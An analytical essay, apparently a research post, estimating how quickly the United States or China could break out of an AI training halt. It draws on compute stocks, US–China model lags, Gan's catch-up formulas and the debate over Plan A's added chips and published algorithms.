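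After an open break, China would probably lose its rented compute too, because Washington could press the owners to cut off Chinese customers. Those million or so H100-equivalents are mostly in South-East Asia, and many belong to American companies or contain American chips. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Washington was already moving against rented and smuggled chips in November 2026. Even if China kept access, ChinaTalk doubts that its developers could use the chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such distances. A reader replied that rules against exporting Chinese users' data are the bigger obstacle.

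Together, the steps give a rough timetable for a restart after a fairly short halt. The run times come from the two rows for a tenth of the chips. The other times are guesses based on the evidence from OpenAI.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Free chips and load weights | 1 week | 1 week |
| Prepare staff, software and data | 2–4 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
| Training run | 24 days to 4 months | 66 days to 11 months |
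| Post-training and tests | 1–2 months | 1–2 months |
| Total | about 2.5–7 months | about 4–14 months |

After a halt of ten years, the second row could be the longest in the table for both countries.

### When AI does part of the research

These timetables assume that people do the research at the pace of recent years. Developers' models now do a growing share of it, and the records developers published in 2026 give some idea of how much faster a restart might go.

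One of these is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every word in the test. A model that gave each correct word a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92.

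*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next word a 37% chance, the model at 0.76 gave it 47%, and a model at the next stage would give it about 50%.

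*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, fits two straight lines to data on pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one. A government that estimated a rival's breakout time from the years before 2026 could be wrong by a factor of seven.

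People disagree about how much AI caused this acceleration. gw attributes it to a backlog at OpenAI, which spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and put two years of research and extra compute into a few models at once. The timing fits this explanation well, because the break in the record coincides with Spud, the first of those models. A halt could produce a similar backlog. Any ideas and chips that had built up would go into the first runs after the restart, so progress could jump even if AI did none of the research.

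Part of the jump could also be measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, according to Mowshowitz, and OpenAI admits that its test used little text. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can change the average loss per piece. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Broader indices of finished models' capabilities don't show the same break. In December, METR offered the hypothesis that this is because models may differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers, as described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

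Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own curve. Much of the early progress after a restart could come from reinforcement learning, and the curve wouldn't show it.

OpenAI has published more direct figures on how much work its agents do. By mid-August 2026 they were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, up from less than one before June. But high-level planning was still a very small part of their output, and someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

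Having AI do a larger share of the work doesn't translate directly into faster progress. In July, METR (2026) collected researchers' own estimates of how much their productivity had increased. These ranged from about twofold to fourfold, but METR warned that they are hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code with Mythos, but nobody knows how much research that represents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined Anthropic's own evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and even the researchers who saw all of it were unsure how to interpret it.

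In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI speeding up research explains Anthropic's gains at all. OpenAI's progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, which could be the same one-off gain arriving a year later. If AI were speeding up research by itself, the companies that already had the first gain should be speeding up again, but the index shows little sign of that. OpenAI's loss record may be such a sign, so the argument over its cause matters.

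Faster research would help most with preparation and testing. It can't make chips run faster, but it can speed up the gains in algorithms, which already cut the operations needed by about two-thirds a year. Suppose China faced the 11-month run in the table. If its developers first spent six months on research at the usual pace, the run would shrink to a little over six months, and they would finish later than if they had started at once. At twice that pace, the run would shrink to under four months, and they would finish more than a month earlier than if they had started at once. Strong AI researchers could make it sensible to delay the big run, and inspectors or spies would then have no run to detect for the first six months.

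This help also requires compute. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000. OpenAI expects compute to limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. A country with fewer chips and weaker models would get less research out of its agents, so automated research probably widens the American advantage in a restart.

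### Resuming first and getting ahead

The United States would resume faster because it has more chips, much larger single sites, and stronger models to help its developers. Its lead in chips might amount to about eight months of progress, since training runs that grow fivefold a year take about that long to become 2.8 times larger.

But the size of a training run doesn't reliably predict the quality of the model. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any developer had used before, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. Some observers blame weaker algorithms. A Chinese developer with good methods could therefore produce a model as good as one from an American run several times larger.

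The effect of a restart also depends on which country leaves. If only China left the agreement, the speed of an American restart would not matter until Washington decided to resume training, and China's first new model would have to make up a lag of several months to take the lead. If only the United States left, its first successful run would take it past the frozen frontier. If both left on the same day, the American lead would probably grow at first, because the Chinese run would take longer. After that, the gap would depend on how much Chinese developers could learn from American models and research papers without repeating the work.

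## How does the size of the gap change the time a follower needs?

A follower that left a halt would first have to close the gap between its best model and the leader's. Analysts usually measure that gap as the number of months since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored 145. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147, so Moonshot was almost seven months behind. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

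### Measuring the lag in 2026

Estimates of the US–China gap in 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking tests it was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2.

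Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar lag in hacking. It estimates that recent open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, perform like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months across all skills between January and May 2026. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these figures are a fair guide to China's position.

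Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and estimates of the gap diverged. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held.

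Government testers were less impressed. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average of the 32 needed to break into a simulated company network, and the best American models reached step 28 or 29. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models could run any code they chose on the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 never could. The testers called these results preliminary and based their overall score for Kimi K3 on the second test alone.

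Some organisations report the gap as a percentage rather than in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had already described the gap as almost completely closed. These percentages are hard to convert into months, and they shrink when the tests become too easy. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5% on one set of competition maths problems, but 42% and 80% on a test that involved rewriting a program in a different programming language. CAISI had kept the second test private, so developers couldn't have trained their models on it.

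The same China Daily article quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thinks China is two to three months behind. But the lag may have been growing again by the end of the year. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that it could reach nine months. The causes include export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

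All of these measurements compare public models, which companies finish some time before releasing. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. Kimi scored 54 and Opus 53 on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, so the lag looked like two months at most. But Anthropic already had Mythos running internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The commenter thought this difference in release delays alone brought the true gap to about six months.

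A halt would freeze unreleased models as well as released ones, so the gap between companies' internal models matters more for breakout than the gap between their products. Neither government can measure the internal gap from outside. Chinese companies could also be holding back models, which would make the gap smaller than it looks. AI research is the skill that matters most for breakout, and few public benchmarks test it directly.

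Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* starts with a lag of six months, which is near the middle of these estimates.

### Research and copying

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, for AI that automates the engineering part of AI research, to 1, for AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The leader's speed on this scale is:

leader's speed = research productivity × √(compute used for research)

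Research productivity rises tenfold between 0 and 1. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a country needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so research capacity, the square root of compute, doubles every year.

The follower can also learn from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The follower's own research follows the same rule as the leader's, but at a lower level. The other term is diffusion, the progress the follower gets from the leader's published, copied or leaked methods and models. Gan assumes diffusion closes a fixed share, δ (delta), of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion stops once the follower catches up, because it has nothing left to copy.

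For simplicity, suppose the follower's own research adds a constant 1 point a month, diffusion closes 13.2% of the gap each month, and the gap is 29.4 points. At first diffusion adds 3.9 points a month, so the follower gains 4.9 points a month in total. If the leader was moving at the same speed before it halted, the gap was equal to six months of progress, which is the raw lead.

As the gap shrinks after the leader halts, diffusion adds less each month. Six months after the halt, the follower still has 9.2 points to go and has slowed to 2.2 points a month. It takes another six months to finish because it covers the last part almost entirely through its own research.

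The exact time takes a little algebra. If a is the speed of the follower's own research and G is the gap, then the gap shrinks each month by:

a + δG = δ × (G + a/δ)

The quantity in brackets therefore shrinks at the steady rate δ, much as a radioactive material decays. In the example, a/δ is 7.6 points, so the quantity starts at 37 points and has to fall to 7.6, at which point the gap is zero. That is a fall by a factor of 4.9. At a rate of 13.2% a month it takes ln(4.9) / 0.132, or 12 months. In general, the catch-up time is:

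T = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δG/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts, and in the example it is 3.9. The raw lead is G / (a + δG), so the ratio of the catch-up time to the raw lead depends only on u:

T / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When u is 3.9, this ratio is 2, so a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. When u is close to zero, the ratio is close to 1, because a follower that does nearly all its own research barely slows down when the leader stops.

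### Starting from a smaller gap

A smaller gap shortens the catch-up time, but less than proportionally. With the same a and δ, halving the gap to 14.7 points, or three months of the leader's progress, cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2. Halving it again cuts the time to about 5.1 months. Each halving removes the part of the gap that the follower would have covered fastest, when it had the most to copy.

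However, a three-month lag couldn't last with these values of a and δ. The follower would gain 2.95 points a month and the leader 4.9, so the lag would grow back towards six months while both kept advancing. The lag might be that short temporarily, for instance just after a strong Chinese release. For it to stay at three months, the follower would have to copy faster or do more of its own research than the example assumes. These two cases give quite different catch-up times, and the table applies Gan's formula to each.

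| Lag when the halt begins | Lag is temporarily short (same a and δ) | Follower copies faster | Follower does more research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 8.2 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 1.5 months | 5.1 months | 3 months | 1.7 months |

So a government that knew only that its rival was three months behind couldn't tell whether it had eight months or less than four. It would also need to know how the rival got so close.

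The same is true of a six-month lag. Gan kept the lag and the follower's initial speed fixed and replaced some of the diffusion with the follower's own research. When diffusion's share of the follower's progress falls from 81% to 61%, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 9.1. At 41% it is 7.6 months, and with no diffusion it is 6 months, the same as the lag.

If the leader slows down before the halt while the follower keeps going at full speed, it starts the halt with a smaller lead. In the example, if the leader went at half speed for a long time, its lead would shrink to about 11 points and the catch-up time would fall to under seven months. Even when both countries race at full speed, the catch-up time in Gan's main scenario dips from 12 months to a low of 9.9, so the date of the halt makes some difference.

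### A follower that cannot copy

The leader could stop publishing, guard its models better and block distillation, and the follower would then have to catch up by its own research alone. Gan gives a separate formula for this case:

T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) / κ]

L is the lag, in months of the leader's full-speed progress. κ (kappa) is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's. Capacity scales with the square root of compute, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute has a κ of one half. γ (gamma) is the rate at which research capacity grows. If capacity doubles every year, γ is ln(2)/12, or about 0.058 a month.

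The formula comes from comparing two amounts of work. The leader did the research that separates the two countries in its last L months. It had less compute then than it has now, so this work equals slightly less than L months at its current capacity:

(1 − e^(−γL)) / γ

For a lag of six months, this is about 5.1 months of work. The follower starts at a fraction κ of the leader's capacity, which also grows, so in T months it does this much:

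κ × (e^(γT) − 1) / γ

Setting the two amounts equal and solving for T gives the formula. Research productivity cancels because both countries must cover the same part of the scale and get the same help from their models at each point.

| Lag | A quarter of the leader's compute | Half | The same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.8 months | 3.5 months | 2.6 months |
| 6 months | 8.0 months | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
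| 12 months | 12.0 months | 9.3 months | 7.0 months |

A follower with the same compute as the leader needs less time than the lag, because it has more chips than the leader had when it did the same work. A follower with half the leader's compute and a six-month lag needs exactly six months, because it now has as much compute as the leader had six months ago. All of these times are for a follower that defects on the first day of the halt. If it waits, it needs less time because its stock of chips grows.

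The column for a quarter of the leader's compute is probably the closest to China's position, since China has about a fifth of America's AI supercomputing power. But a country with so little compute couldn't have stayed six months behind by its own research alone, which would have taken about half of the leader's compute, so some of its progress must have come from copying. The eight months in the table therefore apply only if the copying stops when the halt begins. If it continued, catching up would take closer to seven months, judging by Gan's results for followers that mix copying and research.

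More compute can also make up for a longer lag. A follower three months behind with a quarter of the leader's compute needs 4.8 months, about as long as one six months behind with equal compute. A government that considered only the lag could overlook a rival that was far behind but had many chips.

### When the two countries are level

Catch-up time is zero when the countries are level, but it stops being a useful measure before that point because small gaps are hard to measure. A follower one month behind with equal compute would catch up in about four weeks, but nobody could be confident that the gap was one month. Eight points on Epoch AI's index amount to about four months, and a single model's score is uncertain by roughly two points either way, so a measured lead of one month might really be zero or two. The countries might not agree on which of them was ahead.

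Gan's decisive lead is a better endpoint here, because a country a few weeks ahead would gain little if its rival could restart and overtake it. If two countries are equal when a halt begins, a defector needs six months to build a lead worth six months of full-speed progress, because it continues at the pace it would have kept without the agreement.

This finish line also works for countries that are nearly level, because the time a follower needs changes gradually as the gap closes instead of dropping to zero. Suppose the defector has to pass the frozen frontier and then go as far beyond it as the leader could have gone in six months. A follower one month behind with equal compute would need about 6.7 months, so a small lead makes little difference. A follower six months behind with a quarter of the leader's compute, and no copying, would need about 15 months.

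### How reliable is the twelve-month figure?

Gan's model assumes the twelve-month catch-up time rather than deriving it. Gan takes this figure, and a raw lead of four to eight months, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for regulating American AI companies. Both figures are the forecasters' judgements. For them to be consistent, diffusion must account for 81% of the follower's initial progress in the full version of the model. Nobody has measured this share, and it is sensitive to the lead. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a four-month lead implies 94% and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

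Gan also tried a slower scenario, in which the leader takes 36 months instead of 18 to get from one end of the scale to the other at full speed. The catch-up time was still twelve months because Gan had adjusted the follower's numbers to produce that result again. The test shows that Gan's conclusions about later dates in the halt don't depend much on the pace of progress, but it isn't evidence that a real follower would need a year.

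A stronger reason to doubt the figure is that it requires the follower's own research to run at 13% of the leader's pace. By Gan's square-root rule, the leader could reach that pace with 1.7% of its compute, and China's compute would give it about 45% of the American pace. Chinese developers may get much less out of their chips because the chips and software are worse, or they may use fewer of them for research. But these handicaps would have to cancel out more than nine-tenths of their compute to slow them to 13% of the American pace.

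If the follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace, Gan's model gives a catch-up time of 7.6 months. This seems a better estimate for China than 12 months, if the lag really is six months. The square-root rule is an assumption. If research speed were proportional to compute, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute and no copying would need 9.5 months instead of 8, and one with equal compute would need 3.5 months instead of 4.4.

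Gan's model of diffusion is also a guess. It assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, which simplifies the mathematics, but copying may not work so smoothly. A follower could quickly distil most of what a public model can do, then find that the rest depended on methods it had never seen. The last part of the gap would then take longer to close than the formula implies. During a halt, the leader would have no new methods to publish, but its existing models would still answer customers' questions, and a follower could keep training on the answers.

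Another objection is that catching up might not matter much, because in Gan's run of a 36-month halt the overtaken leader still reaches the top of the scale first. It gets there in month 39.6, three and a half months after it restarts. Its research capacity has doubled three times during the halt, so it covers in those months what would have taken 18 months at the beginning. The follower would need about 48 months.

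Gan acknowledges this, but the leader's comeback also depends on the assumption that the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which is the least plausible number in the model. If Gan's equations are rerun with that figure at 27%, and the follower still starts six months behind, it reaches the end in about 37 months, more than two months before the leader. At 42%, it gets there in about 31 months, while the leader is still waiting for the halt to end.

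## Why would the warning shrink while both sides comply?

The catch-up times given so far are for a follower that defects on the first day of a halt. The same follower would need less time in the second year, and less still in the third, even if both countries had complied until then. Unless a halt on training better models also limits chips, companies will keep buying them to serve customers, and a government that later defects can switch those chips to training.

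Gan's model assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout a halt. After two years of compliance, each country has sixteen times as much compute as when it signed, but their best models, and the gap between them, are unchanged.

### The same gap with more chips

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives the catch-up time of the baseline follower, which starts six months behind, for several defection dates.

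| Months into the halt | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time in months | 12 | 10.25 | 8.61 | 7.10 | 5.74 |

Suppose the follower defects a year into the halt and inspectors detect it ten months later. Ten months would have been soon enough if the follower had defected on the first day, when catching up took twelve months. A year in, catching up takes less than nine months, so the follower passes the leader's frozen level more than a month before inspectors find out.

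The warning shrinks because the follower's own research speeds up as it gains chips, while copying from the leader doesn't depend on chips, at least in the model. In the simplified example from the previous section, own research adds 1 point a month on the first day and copying adds 3.9. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so own research adds 2 points a month after one year and 4 after two. In the catch-up formula, ln(1 + u) / δ, the ratio u of copying to own research falls from 3.9 to 1.9 and then to 1.0. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.2 and then 5.1, slightly less than in the full model.

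Those are also the times for a follower whose gap on the first day was a half or a quarter as large, because u depends on the gap divided by the speed of the follower's own research. In this version of the model, a year of compliance shortens the catch-up time as much as halving the gap would. Gan proves that the catch-up time keeps falling towards zero if the halt continues. The leader's chips also multiply, which would help it recover after a restart but doesn't delay the day the follower catches up.

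If the follower copies less, the leader starts with less time and loses a larger share of it. All followers in this table start six months behind, and times are in months.

| Follower | First day | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of early progress from copying (baseline) | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| 61% from copying | 9.1 | 5.91 | 3.55 |
| 41% from copying | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
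| No copying, half the leader's compute | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| No copying, the leader's compute | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

After two years, the baseline follower still needs 48% of its original time, and the follower with half the leader's compute and no copying needs 28%. The row for 41% is probably closest to China's position, if the lag is six months. On those figures, Washington would have 7.6 months of warning on the first day of a halt and about 2.5 months two years later.

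### Rivals that start level

If the two countries are equal in capability and compute, a breakout means building a decisive lead. The time this takes is:

(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

Δ is the decisive lead, in months of full-speed progress from the start of the halt, d is the number of months since the halt began, and γ is the growth rate of research capacity. If a twelve-month lead is decisive, the breakout time is 12 months at the start, 7.02 after a year and 3.86 after two. The baseline follower's time falls more slowly because part of its progress still comes from copying, which doesn't speed up.

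A simple calculation gives the same numbers. When research capacity grows at a steady percentage rate, the amount of research a country does is proportional to the rise in its capacity. If capacity starts at 1 and doubles every year, twelve months of full-speed work corresponds to a rise from 1 to 2. A country that defects after a year starts at 2 and has to do the same amount of work, so its capacity must rise to 3. That 50% growth takes 7.02 months. A country that defects after two years starts at 4 and must reach 5, and that 25% growth takes 3.86 months.

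If compute stopped growing, capacity would stay at 1 and the same work would take twelve months whenever the country defected. The passage of time shortens nothing by itself. Applying the formula to other growth rates shows how much depends on this one assumption:

| Compute doubles every | First day | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
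| 12 months | 12 months | 8.9 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months (Gan) | 12 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 4.8 months | 1.5 months |

The last row also applies if compute doubles every six months and research speed rises in proportion to compute instead of its square root.

How fast the warning shrinks depends on growth in the defector's chips, so the two governments could lose time at different speeds. A leader that defects already has the better AI and gains nothing by copying. If it needs another twelve months of full-speed progress for a decisive lead, Beijing's time to respond falls faster, from 12 months to 7.02 to 3.86, while Washington's falls from 12 to 8.61 to 5.74. The real difference might be larger. Huawei's Horinger campus is projected to grow by about a third in a little over a year, far less than the fourfold yearly growth in Gan's model. If a halt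 left American export controls in place, China's chips would probably multiply more slowly than America's, and Beijing's warning would shrink faster than Washington's.

### Plan A and "dry tinder"

Plan A has the same problem on a larger scale, because it adds chips deliberately. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. The wood is the added chips, and the fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next.

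Plan A holds back software, meaning the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, from about 2030, while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Those figures come from the AI Futures Project's own supplement, where compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then by between 1.3 and 2 times a year from 2034. Forethought uses the planners' estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, if the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take a couple of weeks in 2033 or a single day in 2040.

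These numbers are sensitive to the factor of five. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, posted the day after the scenario came out, gives a best guess of six, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Gan's square-root rule implies about 3.2. The table applies each factor to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Collapse in 2033 | Collapse in 2040 |
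|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (Gan's rule) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 5 (Forethought) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 (the planners' best guess) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 (top of their range) | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are hard to believe because a speed-up of 600 times requires almost no waiting for results. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some research steps take a fixed amount of time, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result however many chips are available. If a tenth of the year were waiting that no chip could shorten, the explosion would take about seven weeks after a collapse in 2033 and five weeks after one in 2040. Researchers in a hurry would reorganise their work to wait less, so these aren't firm lower limits. The shorter period to 2033 makes a more credible case, and even seven weeks would leave the other government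 very little time.

Gan's breakout time is how long a defector takes to pass a frozen frontier or gain a set lead. Forethought instead measures how fast the whole race would go once it restarted. Gan's formula for equal rivals can roughly estimate breakout time during the full pause that Plan A schedules from 2035 to 2040. If compute during the pause grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, the middle of the planners' range, a breakout time of 12 months in 2035 falls to about 4 months by 2040. At Gan's rate, a doubling every six months, it would fall to about 16 days.

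Plan A would also make the two countries more equal. China's share of the world's compute would rise from 8% before the deal to 20% by 2040, while the United States' share would fall from 80% to 35%, and developers everywhere would publish their algorithms. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier. Forethought worries that China would be much better placed to win a race that followed a collapse. It also worries that during the 2030s more and more companies and countries would gain enough compute and software for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. A government that suspected any of them of planning one might be tempted to start first.

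The strength of this objection depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion was coming anyway and was almost certain to end in disaster, making it faster does little extra harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented one, and the risk of extinction was 10%, a deal that removed the shortage and then collapsed could leave the world worse off than no deal. Forethought still thinks the plan's basic logic is sound.

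### Why the planners want more chips

The AI Futures Project wants AI to improve slowly during the agreement, because better models could help researchers learn how to make AI safe. That improvement has to come from algorithms or chips. Algorithms are information and would leak to covert projects, whereas inspectors can count and guard chips. Extra chips also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that reasons in internal codes, but it may need more compute to reach the same ability. The planners call this extra compute a safety tax.

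*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* acknowledges that the extra compute could easily make a failed slowdown riskier than none. Daniel Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a race after a collapse might start with ten to a hundred times as much compute. The planners propose making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its post-deal data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own data centres before the other could seize them. Both would then fall back on reserve chips kept in "cold storage", in roughly the proportions they had before the deal. If that worked, it would undo most of the effect of the extra chips on breakout time.

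Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Detection might take days, and by then the defector could have copied its weights and methods elsewhere. It might also defend its data centres with troops, or secretly disable the switches meant to shut down its chips. The hardest step would be deciding to go ahead. Nuclear powers hold back because the other side would retaliate, but a government that caught its rival cheating here would hold back because it would lose its own data centres too, and probably most of its factories and robots, which could otherwise rebuild the chips quickly. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because its compute would drop from more than half of America's to about a tenth. This seems to me the strongest objection, since China needs the threat most but would be least credible in making it.

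In a follow-up post, the planners suggest writing a version of Plan A that limits compute instead of algorithms, which they say would be easier to enforce. Forethought leans towards limiting compute at first, with slow progress in software, arguing that governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to get rid of them. Whether such limits would hold breakout time steady depends as much on algorithms as on chips.

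### Better algorithms

Gan's formula counts only chips. Researchers may also find better training methods during a halt, or obtain their rival's, and a country that defected could use them at once. Researchers have recently cut the computation needed for training by two-thirds a year, which has the same effect as tripling a country's chips each year.

A rough test is to treat the tripling as extra compute in the formula for equal rivals. If chips stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at that pace, a breakout time of 12 months would fall to 7.7 after one year and 4.8 after two, nearly as steep a fall as from chips alone. If both continued, it would fall to 5.2 months and then 1.8. The test is too pessimistic in assuming that a halt doesn't slow research on algorithms. But it counts only the effect on research speed and leaves out the better model that a defector could train immediately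 with existing methods.

A halt on chips might also slow progress in algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how spending on compute leads to better algorithms, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. They start from METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, as compute did. From this they derive that growth in AI's abilities is proportional to growth in compute, and they report limited experimental evidence that fits. However, their model rules out the software-only explosion that Plan A's planners fear. The planners don't know how much a limit on large experiments would slow software progress, and they list the question for further research.

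Under Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, companies can study new algorithms but must publish them, and the participating countries then decide which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that this creates a public library of banned methods that a defector could use. The rule drew some of the sharpest criticism when the project announced the scenario on LessWrong. One critic there argued that somebody would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to make sharing advanced AI research a crime, as the United States has done with sensitive radar technology since the Second World War.

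The planners replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that rules on what researchers may say to each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. They also expected companies to have less reason to invent better methods if competitors could copy them immediately. The critic answered that researchers had always given their best ideas away. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its rivals built their businesses on it. One planner, Romeo Dean, has since accepted part of this argument. According to a commenter, he said on a podcast that the slowdown in algorithms has to come from regulation, "instead of just trusting the transparency to do enough."

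It isn't clear that regulators could do it. Another commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model slightly smarter. By the time American officials notice, European and American companies have copied it, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. Even if algorithms took twice as long to improve and no new chips were added, the breakout time in the formula would still fall from 12 months to about 9.4 after one year and 7.3 after two.

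The critic proposed that Chinese officials work inside American laboratories and American officials inside Chinese ones. A third commenter replied that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough, and either could use it in secret. This is a serious objection for a halt between two countries, because secrecy would keep the method from everyone except the two parties most able to break the agreement.

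### How much a leaked method is worth

The benefit of a new algorithm often depends on how many chips the user has. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. To match the transformer, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute in training runs of about 10^15 operations, and about 28 times as much at 10^17. The researchers estimated that it would need 91 times as much at the scale of the original 2017 transformer. A hidden project with few chips would gain less from such a method than a country that openly left a halt and used its whole stock. So the chips and algorithms that build up during a halt can make each other more valuable.

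Sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute than frontier AI uses have been rare, according to a reply to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. This makes the critic's modest-hardware scenario less likely in any one year, though a halt of several decades would leave many years in which it could happen.

*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* estimates that under full publication, a hidden project could still use about 38% of the declared projects' progress. The estimate assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data, about two-thirds of which would leak, and the other half from training compute, a tenth of which would leak through stolen weights. The figure would fall to 24% if auditors worked in isolation and released only filtered findings, and to 7% under the strictest secrecy.

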